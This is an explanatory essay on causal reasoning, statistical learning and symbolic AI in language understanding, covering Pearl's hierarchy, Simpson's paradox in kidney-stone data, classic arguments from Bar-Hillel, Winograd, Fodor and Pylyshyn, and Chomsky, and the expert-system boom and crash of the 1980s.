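# Causal Reasoning, Statistical Learning and the Fate of Symbolic AI in Language Understanding

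## What do "statistical", "symbolic" and "causal" mean?

Natural language understanding is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) that tries to get computers to grasp what people write and say, well enough to answer a question, carry out an instruction or translate a sentence. Two traditions have competed in it since the 1950s. In symbolic AI, people write knowledge down as explicit statements, and a program applies rules to draw conclusions from them. In statistical learning, a program fits a model to the regularities in a large body of data, such as which words tend to follow which, without anyone writing the rules. The large language models behind today's chatbots belong to the statistical tradition. Critics have objected all along that a machine cannot come to understand cause and effect by fitting patterns, and many of them conclude that language understanding needs symbolic knowledge.

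Funding and interest in AI have collapsed twice, in periods that researchers call AI winters. The first lasted from the mid-1970s to about 1980. The second ran from about 1987 to the mid-1990s and followed the commercial failure of many expert systems, which are symbolic programs that apply specialists' rules in one narrow field. Language researchers began to turn from rules to statistics during this second winter.

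### Predicting the next word from counts

A language model is a program trained to assign a probability to each word that might come next in a text. The simplest kind is trained only by counting which words follow which. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, train one on three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times, followed twice by "am" and once by "do", so after "I" the model gives "am" a probability of 2/3, "do" a probability of 1/3 and every other word zero.

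The same procedure works on real text. Jurafsky and Martin apply it to 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a program about restaurants in Berkeley, California. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and is followed by "want" 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is 0.33. Multiplying such probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, which is about 0.00003 for "i want english food". The counts reflect some grammar, since the word after "to" is usually a verb. They also reflect the users' tastes, since "chinese" followed "want" about six times as often as "english" did.

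This model uses only the preceding word. Counting longer strings soon fails because people keep producing new sentences, and even the whole web doesn't contain most of them. Large language models replace the table of counts with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The network can use thousands of preceding words and gives sensible probabilities to strings that never occurred in its training text. Developers often train it further by trial and reward, but its basic task is still to predict words.

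A program that keeps fairly simple counts of the preceding words can predict the next word pretty well without any knowledge of the world. Jurafsky and Martin (2008) make this point in *Speech and Language Processing* with the example "I notice three guys standing on the", which a person can finish by drawing on what they know about streets and corners.

### Deriving an answer from rules

A symbolic program has a knowledge base, which is a stored collection of statements, and an inference engine, which derives new statements from the stored ones. Here is a knowledge base of five statements:

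1. Olga is the mother of Pip.
2. Pip is an otter.
3. The mother of an otter is an otter.
4. Every otter is a mammal.
5. Every mammal has lungs.

Suppose we ask the engine whether Olga has lungs. No statement mentions both Olga and lungs, so the engine has to derive the answer. It combines statements 1, 2 and 3 to add a new statement, that Olga is an otter. It then uses statement 4 to add that Olga is a mammal, and statement 5 to add that Olga has lungs. If the five statements are true, the answer must be true as well, and anyone can check the steps. The engine needs no examples of otters with lungs.

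The engine cannot determine whether Olga can swim, however, until somebody types in another statement. People know a huge number of these everyday facts but rarely write them down, because nearly everyone already knows them. AI researchers call this common-sense knowledge, and it has been the hardest kind for builders of symbolic systems to supply.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Neither example involves cause and effect. The standard vocabulary for causation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorts questions into a three-level hierarchy.

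| Level | Notation | Typical question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | P(y\|x) | What does observing x suggest about y? | What does a symptom reveal about a disease? |
| Intervention (doing) | P(y\|do(x)) | What happens to y if I do x? | Will aspirin cure my headache? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | P(y_x\|x′, y′) | What would have happened had I acted differently? | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

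P(y|x) is the probability of y among the cases where x holds. A shop's records might show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, and the next-word probabilities above are of the same type. P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody steps in and makes x hold. The two can differ widely. When a barometer reads low, rain is more likely than usual, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the chance of rain. In Pearl's example, a shop owner wants to know what would happen if the shop doubled its prices. Its old sales figures are a poor guide, because there was some reason for past high prices, and customers may have been responding to that reason too.

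The counterfactual expression stands for the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred. For example, if somebody took an aspirin (x′) and their headache went away (y′), it is the probability that the headache would have gone away without the aspirin (x).

Information from one level is enough to answer questions at that level and below, but generally not above it, a limit that later work proved as a theorem. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) states that every step up requires stronger assumptions or better data. The extra ingredient is a causal model, which describes what produces what and can be used to work out the effect of an action.

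### The kidney stones

A medical study from the 1980s shows how much the difference between seeing and doing can matter. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. Among their patients, 350 had open surgery (treatment A) and 350 had a keyhole operation through a small puncture (treatment B). They counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones were gone or measured less than 2 millimetres. A succeeded in 78% of patients and B in 83%.

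So B looks better. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) splits the same patients by the size of their stones:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A, open surgery, did better on both small and large stones but worse overall. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened because the doctors knew how large the stones were and chose treatments accordingly. Of the patients with large stones, 77% had open surgery, compared with 24% of those with small ones. Large stones are harder to clear with any method, so most of A's cases were difficult. Stone size is a confounder here, meaning a factor that influences both the choice of treatment and the result.

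A hospital that must choose between the methods wants to know P(cure|do(A)), the share of all 700 patients who would recover if every one of them had open surgery. Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim (2021), in *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary*, derive it in three steps. First they split the probability by stone size s:

P(cure|do(A)) = Σ P(cure|s, do(A)) × P(s|do(A)), summing over small and large.

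Next, giving a patient a treatment cannot change the size of the stone that the patient arrived with, so P(s|do(A)) is just P(s), the share of all patients with stones of that size. Last, they assume that among patients with stones of the same size, the ones who got A were no better or worse off to begin with than the ones who got B. Then P(cure|s, do(A)) equals the success rate in the table. Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones, which gives:

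- Treatment A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833
- Treatment B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

A now leads by 83% to 78%, almost exactly the reverse of the raw totals. A's raw total uses the same two success rates with different weights. Only a quarter of the patients who had open surgery had small stones, so the total is 0.931 × 0.25 + 0.730 × 0.75, or 0.78. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) points out that a hospital that saw B's 83% and moved everybody to B would be disappointed.

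The arithmetic is easy, but the assumptions are hard to justify, and more data of the same kind would not help. *Confounding*, a post on the researcher Léon Bottou's website, suggests that the more experienced surgeons may have been available only for some patients, which would have affected both the choice of operation and its outcome, but says there is no way to know. Choosing treatments at random would have settled the matter, because a coin toss does not depend on the stones or the surgeons.

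Adjusting for a third factor can also be a mistake. Suppose the two rows of the table separated patients who did and did not develop an infection after the operation, and the operation itself affected the risk of infection. The choice of treatment would then change how many patients fell into each row, and the second step of the derivation would fail. If, in addition, nothing had influenced the doctors' choice of treatment, the raw totals would be the right guide and B would be the better operation. The advice would be reversed even though every number in the table was the same. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what affects what, and the table does not contain that information.

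Even the corrected calculation does not show whether open surgery (treatment A) would have cured any particular patient among the 25 whose large stones treatment B failed to clear. The figures imply that among 1,000 patients with large stones, B would cure about 688 and A about 730. A might cure everyone whom B cures and 42 others, in which case a patient whom B has failed would have had roughly a one in seven chance with A. Or A might cure all 312 patients whom B fails but fail 270 whom B would have cured, in which case A would certainly have cured the patient. Both possibilities fit the table, and they would also fit a randomised trial of any size, because each patient gets one treatment and nobody sees the outcome of the other. To narrow the range, a doctor would need to know something about the mechanism, such as why the keyhole operation tends to fail.

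### Symbolic and causal are different properties

The knowledge base about otters is entirely symbolic and does not represent causes. Statement 3 lets the engine infer that Olga is an otter from the fact that her pup Pip is one, although biologically Pip is an otter because Olga is. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on auditing the decisions of AI agents, states that deductive reasoning is not causal reasoning. Deduction tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whereas causal reasoning concerns what would change if somebody acted.

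A symbolic rule may or may not describe a cause. "If it rains, the street gets wet" and "if the street is wet, it has rained" are both useful rules of thumb, and an inference engine applies them in the same way, though only the first runs from cause to effect. If somebody hoses down a dry street, an engine with the second rule wrongly concludes that it has rained. A knowledge base could hold millions of correct statements about which things belong to which categories and still be useless for answering questions about actions. Causal knowledge can also be written in symbols. Pearl does this with diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what, and formal rules for calculating the effect of an intervention.

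Conversely, a program can learn about causes without anything symbolic in it. For example, a website might show each visitor one of two headlines, picked at random, and count the clicks. The counts estimate P(click|do(headline)) directly. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of repeated trial a bandit problem, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) lists it as the typical kind of learning at the level of doing. Zhang and colleagues note that other algorithms search data for the causal structure itself. These algorithms also need assumptions, but the user does not have to draw the arrows by hand.

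"Statistical" describes how a system learns, whatever its data are about. In 2018 Pearl argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association, however sophisticated it is. He revised this view after ChatGPT appeared, saying in an *Amstat News* interview quoted in the post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* that the restrictions no longer hold for language models, since "text may contain information on levels two and three". People write about experiments, accidents and regrets, so a program that learns to predict their sentences is learning from a record of what they did and what they think would have happened otherwise.

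The common slogan that language understanding needs more than statistics contains at least two claims. One is that a machine needs explicit symbols and rules that operate on them. The other is that it needs a model of what causes what, stored in any form. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other. If a neural network learned from data to predict the effects of actions that its training text never described, it would have much of the causal model described in the second claim, and it would be evidence against the first.

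## Why might understanding language require causal or symbolic knowledge?

Critics of statistical language programs have usually started from short, ordinary sentences that any speaker understands at once. They ask what a person has to know to understand them, and whether a program could learn it from data. The best-known arguments concern knowledge of the world, the way thoughts are put together, and the difference between prediction and explanation.

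### The box in the pen

In the 1950s many researchers hoped that computers would soon translate as well as people. The logician Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, answered them with a story about a boy called Little John, who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen," the story continues. Every reader knows that this pen is an enclosure for small children and does not write. Bar-Hillel's argument runs as follows:

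1. To choose the right meaning of "pen", a translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen and does not fit inside a writing pen.
2. Neither the surrounding sentences nor a dictionary contains that knowledge.
3. Nobody can give a machine all the knowledge of this kind that it would need, because that would amount to a universal encyclopedia.
4. So a machine cannot match a qualified human translator without a person to correct its work.

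The second premise contradicts Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had prompted much of the research. Weaver suggested that a program could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who also use their own knowledge. A program that picked the writing sense of "pen" whenever "inkstand" appeared nearby would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right but would misread "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means an enclosure.

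When Bar-Hillel tried the argument on colleagues, they first asked why the machine couldn't have the knowledge too. He called that idea "utterly chimerical". People who know that a room contains exactly eight chairs also know that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. They can't have stored all of these facts, so they must infer them when needed. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might one day make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the same circumstances as a person.

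Bar-Hillel was not defending symbolic AI, but he did not think much of statistical methods either. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the paper to which he attached the demonstration, has a section against the "overestimation of statistics". He admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, but warned against judging progress by the share of ambiguities already solved. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible translations. If a program leaves only four words in doubt, with three candidates each, about eighty translations remain and the job looks almost finished. Bar-Hillel expected the remaining work to take many times more effort than everything before it.

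The first premise is hard to dispute, but the argument went wrong at the third. Bar-Hillel assumed that somebody would have to supply the encyclopedia, and did not consider that a program might learn the sizes of boxes and pens from other texts. Large language models do something like this, and they now handle such sentences routinely. His claim that no "existing or imaginable program" could do so was too strong, although this took about six decades to become clear.

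One detail of his account even favours the statistical side. He noted that the story might be a fairy tale in which a box could be inside a writing pen, so the reader's conclusion is only almost certain. Unlike a strict rule about the sizes of boxes and pens, a probability can allow for that exception.

### The councilmen and the permit

*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971), a doctoral thesis on language understanding, contains an example that involves cause and effect more closely than the sizes of boxes and pens do. Some city councilmen refuse to give a group of women a permit for a demonstration, either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first version and the women in the second.

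French has different words for a masculine and a feminine "they", so anyone translating the sentence into French has to decide who "they" refers to. A later version with "demonstrators" instead of "women" became better known, and sentence pairs of this type became the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test for language programs.

The reader decides who "they" are from the council's reason for refusing, which the word "because" introduces. A demonstration can lead to violence, and refusing the permit may prevent the demonstration, so anyone who fears violence has a reason to refuse. The people who feared it are therefore probably the councilmen. In the version about revolution, councilmen who wanted a revolution would have had little reason to stop the women, while councilmen who opposed one might well refuse to help people who were calling for it. Either way, the reader compares what would happen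 if the council granted the permit with what would happen if it didn't, which is a question about doing in Pearl's hierarchy.

However, a program could find the right answer without any of this. Winograd's own explanation is simply that councilmen usually stand for law and order and are unlikely to be revolutionaries. A program that had only learned which words tend to go together could use this general fact about councilmen. To tell the two methods apart, we would have to change the circumstances. Suppose an earlier sentence had mentioned that the councilmen were revolutionaries and that the women wanted to demonstrate for the king. Then "because they advocated revolution" would refer to the councilmen, so the usual association would give the wrong answer, while causal reasoning would still give the right one.

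### Blocks and restaurants

Understanding other sentences requires knowledge of social customs. Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, gives the example of Sam and Bill, who would like to treat some girls to a film, "but they didn't have any money". Readers take "they" to mean Sam and Bill because they know that the person who invites usually pays. Winograd thought it would be foolish to try to give a program everything that people know, so he gave his program full knowledge of a tiny simulated world, in which a robot arm moved blocks, pyramids and a box on a table.

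In that world the program could use knowledge to interpret a sentence. The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" might refer to a blue pyramid standing on a block, or to a block in the box. The program checked the scene, found that only the second reading made sense, and acted on it. The program was symbolic, and its database included an explicit but very small record of which events had caused which others. It also kept track of the goals behind its actions, so when Winograd asked why it had cleared off a cube, it could answer that it did so to put the cube on another one.

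When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, the program answered that it didn't know. When told to stack up two pyramids, it tried and failed. Its procedures for moving things contained the knowledge that made the attempt fail, but it could not consult those procedures to answer a question.

Roger Schank and Robert Abelson (1975) tried to extend this approach to ordinary life in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*. The paper introduced the script, a description of what normally happens in a familiar situation. A restaurant script contains roles such as customer and waiter, objects such as the menu and the bill, and a chain of events in which each makes the next possible. The customer sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves.

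The program SAM used scripts to fill in what a story left out. In one story, John orders a hot dog in a restaurant, learns there are none, asks for a hamburger instead, gets a burnt one and leaves. The story doesn't mention whether he sat down or paid. When asked, SAM answered that he probably sat down, and that he didn't pay because he was angry about the hamburger and walked out.

A script is a causal model of one situation, stored as symbols. It is useful as long as the story stays close to what its writer foresaw. For unfamiliar situations, where a reader has to work out what somebody is trying to achieve, Schank and Abelson proposed plans. Scripts are also hard to scale, because people know hundreds of routines and somebody would have to write a script for each. The program must also recognise which script fits a story. A program with only a restaurant script is no help with the councilmen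 example. Douglas Lenat later set out to write down everyday knowledge on a far larger scale in the Cyc project.

### John loves the girl

In the 1980s psychologists became enthusiastic about connectionism, the use of neural networks as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) concerns the form in which people hold any thought, not what they know about the world.

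A tourist can learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property of language systematicity, and they think that thought has it too. From there they argue:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
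2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts, which stand for John, the girl and loving, in different arrangements.
3. A neural network does not have parts that can be rearranged in this way, unless it is simply the machinery on which a symbol system runs.
4. So the mind is a symbol system, and neural networks can at most describe the hardware underneath it.

To illustrate the third premise, suppose one unit in a network switches on for "John is the one who loves" and another for "the girl is the one who is loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that nothing ties these units to the ones for "the girl is the one who loves" and "John is the one who is loved". A network might acquire all four and so be able to represent both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". They object that it might equally well acquire only one pair and represent one thought without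 the other, which people apparently never do.

*Systematicity redux* describes a dilemma for connectionists. If their networks cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as theories of the mind. If the networks explain it by implementing a language of thought, meaning a system of mental symbols with a grammar, they are not an alternative to that theory.

Paul Smolensky looked for a way between the two. The method in Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1988), represents each person, and each role that a person can play, by a pattern of numbers spread over several units. The network multiplies a person's pattern by the pattern for the role and adds up the results. Here is an example with made-up numbers, which leaves out the verb because it is the same in both sentences:

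| | Pattern |
|---|---|
| John | (1, 2) |
| The girl | (3, 1) |
| Role: the one who loves | (1, 1) |
| Role: the one who is loved | (1, −1) |

To represent John as the one who loves, we multiply each of John's numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives (1, 1, 2, 2). The girl as the one who is loved gives (3, −3, 1, −1). Their sum, (4, −2, 3, 1), represents "John loves the girl". In the same way, "the girl loves John" is (3, 3, 1, 1) plus (1, −1, 2, −2), which gives (4, 2, 3, −1). Both sentences use the same four units, but the patterns differ. Without the roles, we could only add John's pattern to the girl's, and we would get (4, 3) whoever loved whom.

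The network can also recover the parts. To find out who does the loving in (4, −2, 3, 1), we multiply each pair of numbers by the role's pattern (1, 1), add, and divide by two. That gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and (1, 2) is the pattern for John. Smolensky shows that recovery is exact as long as no role's pattern is a combination of the others. If a structure has too many roles for the number of units, the patterns start to interfere, and recovery gets gradually less accurate instead of failing all at once.

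A network built this way can represent "the girl loves John" whenever it can represent "John loves the girl", although it represents John with a pattern across many units, not with a single unit. Whether that refutes Fodor and Pylyshyn depends on what counts as a symbol. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that such patterns either cannot support systematic operations or merely implement the traditional theory. Smolensky held that the patterns do have parts, in a new mathematical sense that the traditional theory does not cover.

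The philosopher Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a fault in Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument. Everyone in the debate agrees that a network can run a symbol system. But nothing in the argument exempts such networks, so if it worked, it would prove that they are impossible too. Chalmers compares exempting them to proving that life cannot arise on any planet and then, when someone mentions the Earth, saying that the proof was about every other planet.

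Chalmers traces the mistake to a single step, where Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss networks in which one unit stands for one concept and then assert that nothing changes if a concept is spread over many units. A spread-out pattern can vary with the concept's place in the sentence, as the pattern for John does above. Chalmers concedes that this only makes structured thoughts possible, and that the simplest networks don't use it. He also reports an experiment in which a network operated on such patterns directly, without first taking them apart as a symbolic program would.

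That left open whether a network would become systematic through ordinary training, without a designer choosing the roles. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this by training networks to turn commands in a small invented language into actions, such as "walk twice" into two walking actions. A network that had learned "jump" only as a one-word command, and had seen other verbs with "twice", nearly always failed on "jump twice". This looked like strong support for Fodor and Pylyshyn.

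But in 2022 Google researchers got a large language model to solve almost all of these commands, including long ones, by giving it a few examples and prompting it to break each command into simpler ones. In 2023 Lake and Baroni themselves trained a network with no symbolic components on a long series of small invented languages, with the meanings of the words changing from one language to the next. It then combined new words about as systematically as people did in the same tests, though it still had trouble with sentences longer or more complex than those in its training.

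Fodor and Pylyshyn could still answer that people are systematic by nature, while these networks needed the right training. They could also say that a successful network must have implemented a symbol system. The second answer is hard to test unless somebody specifies in advance what such a system would look like in the network's units. Otherwise, every success would count as an implementation, and no result could count against the theory. The experiments do show that a programmer doesn't have to build in the symbols.

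### Predicting and explaining

The linguist Noam Chomsky objects instead that success at prediction is the wrong goal. At a 2011 symposium, he criticized defining success as "approximating unanalyzed data". He later applied the same objection to chatbots in a *New York Times* essay written with another linguist and an AI researcher.

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, ask the reader to imagine holding an apple and letting it go. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation, such as "The apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity," adds that any such object would fall, and why. They argue that intelligence consists in explaining, which includes saying what could not be the case, and that machine learning only describes and predicts. On this view, programs such as ChatGPT are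 not intelligent, however good their predictions get.

In Pearl's terms, the explanation is a counterfactual, but the sentence about opening the hand also goes beyond passive observation, because it states what will happen if somebody acts. The essay's distinction between prediction and explanation therefore doesn't match the distinction between statistical and causal knowledge. A program that could reliably predict the results of actions would already have part of what Chomsky and colleagues say it lacks.

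Chomsky and colleagues also treat as one question whether a language model is a good scientific theory of language and whether it understands anything. Their example for the second is "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They expect a program to misread it as saying that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which does mean that John ate something. This is because, they say, such programs cannot explain the rules of English syntax. Most English speakers can't explain them either, and the essay describes a child's grammar as unconscious. Chomsky and colleagues report no test of the sentence, and the ChatGPT conversation they print is about the ethics of making Mars habitable.

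Their other main claim, which is easier to check, is that these programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally well. They give this as one reason why the programs' predictions will always be "superficial and dubious". In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small language models on English and on altered versions of it, some with rules that linguists believe no human language uses, such as putting a verb's ending four words after the verb. The models learned English better than the altered versions. This is only one set of experiments, but the results contradict the claim.

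*On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, which the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote after the 2011 symposium and before ChatGPT, is the fullest reply to Chomsky on whether a statistical model can be good science. Norvig had spent about fourteen years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he switched to probabilities. He agrees that engineering success proves nothing by itself, but regards it as evidence that a model has got something right.

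Norvig points out that scientists also fit respectable theories to data. Newton's law of gravitation contains a constant that physicists had to estimate from experiments. The ideal gas law ignores the paths of individual molecules, so it is wrong in detail, but it gives good predictions and insight.

Neat, simple rules can be wrong. Norvig tested the spelling rule "I before E except after C" on a trillion words of English text. "I before E" alone gives the right order 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because "cie" (as in "science", "society" and "species") is almost three times as common as "cei". A large table of letter sequences would be far more accurate, although Norvig grants that it would offer no concise insight into how spelling works.

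Norvig also defends probabilistic models against Chomsky's most famous example. In 1957 Chomsky observed that neither "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse had ever occurred in anyone's experience of English, yet only the first is grammatical. He concluded that probability was of little use for studying grammar. A model that only counts word sequences would give both a probability of zero, but statisticians routinely reserve some probability for sequences they haven't seen. Norvig trained a crude model of this kind on books published from 1800 to 1954, and it rated Chomsky's sentence about 10,000 times more probable than the reversed one.

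Another of Chomsky's early arguments does hold. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", the form of the verb depends on "she". Any number of "ever"s can come between them, so a model that uses only a fixed number of preceding words will miss the subject when there are enough of them. Norvig accepts this but replies that it applies to one type of statistical model, and that researchers have since developed many others.

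The remaining disagreement is about how much simplicity matters. Norvig's example is the US Supreme Court, whose judges all shake hands with one another. We can give the number of handshakes for *n* judges as *n*(*n* − 1)/2 or as a table for up to nine judges. Within that range, he says, the formula and the table are the same theory, and people may prefer either. But he admits that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a tenth judge, since it gives 45 handshakes and the table stops at nine. This is the best argument for explanation in the exchange, because it shows that knowing why the numbers are as they are matters when somebody changes the situation that produced them, as it would for the hospital that moved every kidney patient to the keyhole operation.

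### Needed, stored as symbols, or impossible to learn

Even if all of these arguments were sound, they would support different conclusions. The sentences about the pen and the permit would show that a speaker needs knowledge of the world, some of it causal, but not how the speaker has to store it. Winograd and Schank encoded this knowledge as procedures and scripts because they had to enter it by hand. A neural network that had learned from text how big playpens are, or why councils refuse permits, would meet the same need.

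Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about how knowledge is stored. If it succeeded, a mind or machine would need representations built from parts it can recombine. The otter knowledge base in the previous section has such parts but contains no causal knowledge, so a perfectly systematic system could still lack causal knowledge. The argument also doesn't rule out learning, since a network might learn to run a symbol system.

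Only Chomsky's position implies that there is something a program can't learn from data. Chomsky and colleagues write that the correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data", and that children manage because they are born with much of what they need. Supporters of inborn grammar have often cited a 1967 theorem by E. M. Gold. Roughly, if a language could be any of those that a large class of grammars generates, no strategy guarantees that a learner who hears only correct sentences will identify it. Norvig answers that children don't need to get every possible sentence right, and that J. J. Horning proved in 1969 that a learner can identify probabilistic grammars of the same class to within any margin of error.

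Norvig accepts that people have some inborn ability to learn language, and thinks that nobody knows yet how much of it is specific to language. The answer may matter less for machines, because the argument for inborn grammar rests on how little language a child hears, and a large language model trains on vastly more. But the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a learner who has only text, however much of it, can never get from the form of the words to their meaning. They illustrate this with a story about an octopus that listens in on messages between two people.

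## Why did language research turn from rules to statistics?

In 1980 most people who built language programs wrote rules by hand, and by 2000 most of them trained statistical models. During the 1980s companies bought expert systems and found it expensive to keep thousands of rules up to date. Over the same years, speech engineers at IBM got good results by counting words and sounds, and then tried the method on translation. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, played a part in both developments. In the late 1980s it cut its spending on symbolic AI and began paying language researchers to compete on shared tests. The arguments of linguists and philosophers had little to do with the change.

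### A program that configured computers

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers design their own VAX computers from about 420 components. A typical system contained about 90, and most orders were unique. Before the factory could build a machine, someone had to check that the order was complete and work out where each component went. Digital had tried to automate this job with ordinary programs and failed. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took it on in December 1978 with an expert system that he called R1 and Digital called XCON. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes its first two years.

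XCON had a database of components and a working memory that held the order and the layout so far. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules. One of them, slightly shortened, was: if the program is placing modules, the next module is a terminal interface, and a board of the right type has enough free slots, then check whether the cabinet has panel space for the interface.

At each step the inference engine compared every rule with the working memory, picked one whose conditions all held, and carried out its action. If two rules fitted, it chose the more specific one. The action changed the working memory, so different rules fitted at the next step. An order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three ways to continue at each, but XCON's rules were usually enough to choose one without trying the others.

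McDermott wrote the first 250 rules in about three months, and they handled simple orders correctly. He guessed the program had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had three times as many rules, because the special cases took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The experts could tell him what was missing only when they saw the program make a mistake. For two parts of the job, they swore they had told him everything, but they were wrong.

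| Date | Rules | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases that experts pointed out |
| June 1980 | 500 | A rewrite that merged redundant rules |
| December 1980 | 850 | New features, and gaps that the factories reported |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Seven years of use |

In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. The factories then started using it, and between May and December 1980 they filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Wrong or missing rules caused roughly two-fifths of these reports, so the rules failed on about one order in six. The other reports came from errors in the component data or the input, and from confusion among the staff. McDermott's explanation was that the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

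XCON was still a commercial success. By the late 1980s it configured almost every Digital computer and saved the company $25 million a year, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*. But about half of its 6,200 rules changed every year, and Digital developed a new rule language to make them easier to maintain.

Expert systems also had trouble at the edges of their field. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, point out that such programs often contain no statement of where their knowledge ends. In 1984 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave the example of MYCIN, a medical program that recommended antibiotics. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but MYCIN did not account for the diarrhoea, which would have killed the patient long before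 then.

XCON worked despite this limitation because every order it received was for a computer. The limitation is more serious for a program that handles ordinary language, because people can mention anything, and much of what they say is a special case.

### The crash of 1987

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University was the leading promoter of expert systems. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Garvey (2018) argues that Feigenbaum revived American funding by presenting Japan as a threat, since funders no longer believed AI researchers' promises. In 1982 the Japanese government started the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could draw inferences from stored knowledge. Feigenbaum had praised the plan in Tokyo the year before, but in the United States he toured computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. He also co-wrote a book claiming that Japan meant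 to become the dominant industrial power.

Garvey calls the threat empty because the project included no plans for commercial products, but the threat still prompted an American response. Companies set up a research consortium called MCC, where Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984, which outlasted the AI winter. DARPA launched Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme with a budget of about a billion dollars.

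Many of the new AI companies wrote their software in Lisp, a programming language popular in AI laboratories but rare in offices. Several firms sold expensive computers designed to run it. In 1988 a machine from Symbolics, the largest of these firms, cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a general-purpose workstation from Sun started at $14,000 and ran Lisp well enough. Symbolics had lost over $25 million on sales of $104 million in its 1987 financial year. Its competitor Texas Instruments also lost money on AI, partly because a major customer went bankrupt. Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 Net Sales Declined Moderately* identifies that customer as "presumably" Lisp Machine Inc, another maker of such computers.

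Expert systems remained in use after the machines disappeared. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990), an annual review for managers and developers, describes vendors going out of business in 1987 and 1988 while their customers grew steadily more confident. It reports several hundred sizeable expert systems and several thousand smaller ones in use. The editors admitted that their methods were "less than scientific", and they had an interest in the field's survival. But they also reported bad news, such as 1989 sales of about 4,500 mid-priced tools against their forecast of 7,000. Their account suggests that the crash hurt sellers of Lisp products much more than it discredited rules for narrow tasks.

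The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* puts its cost at about ¥54 billion over 11 years and lists five parallel inference machine models, one with 512 processors. A *New York Times* story that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that Japan's computer industry did not want the technology. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Japan had kept to a plan that looked sensible in 1982 while the industry went in another direction.

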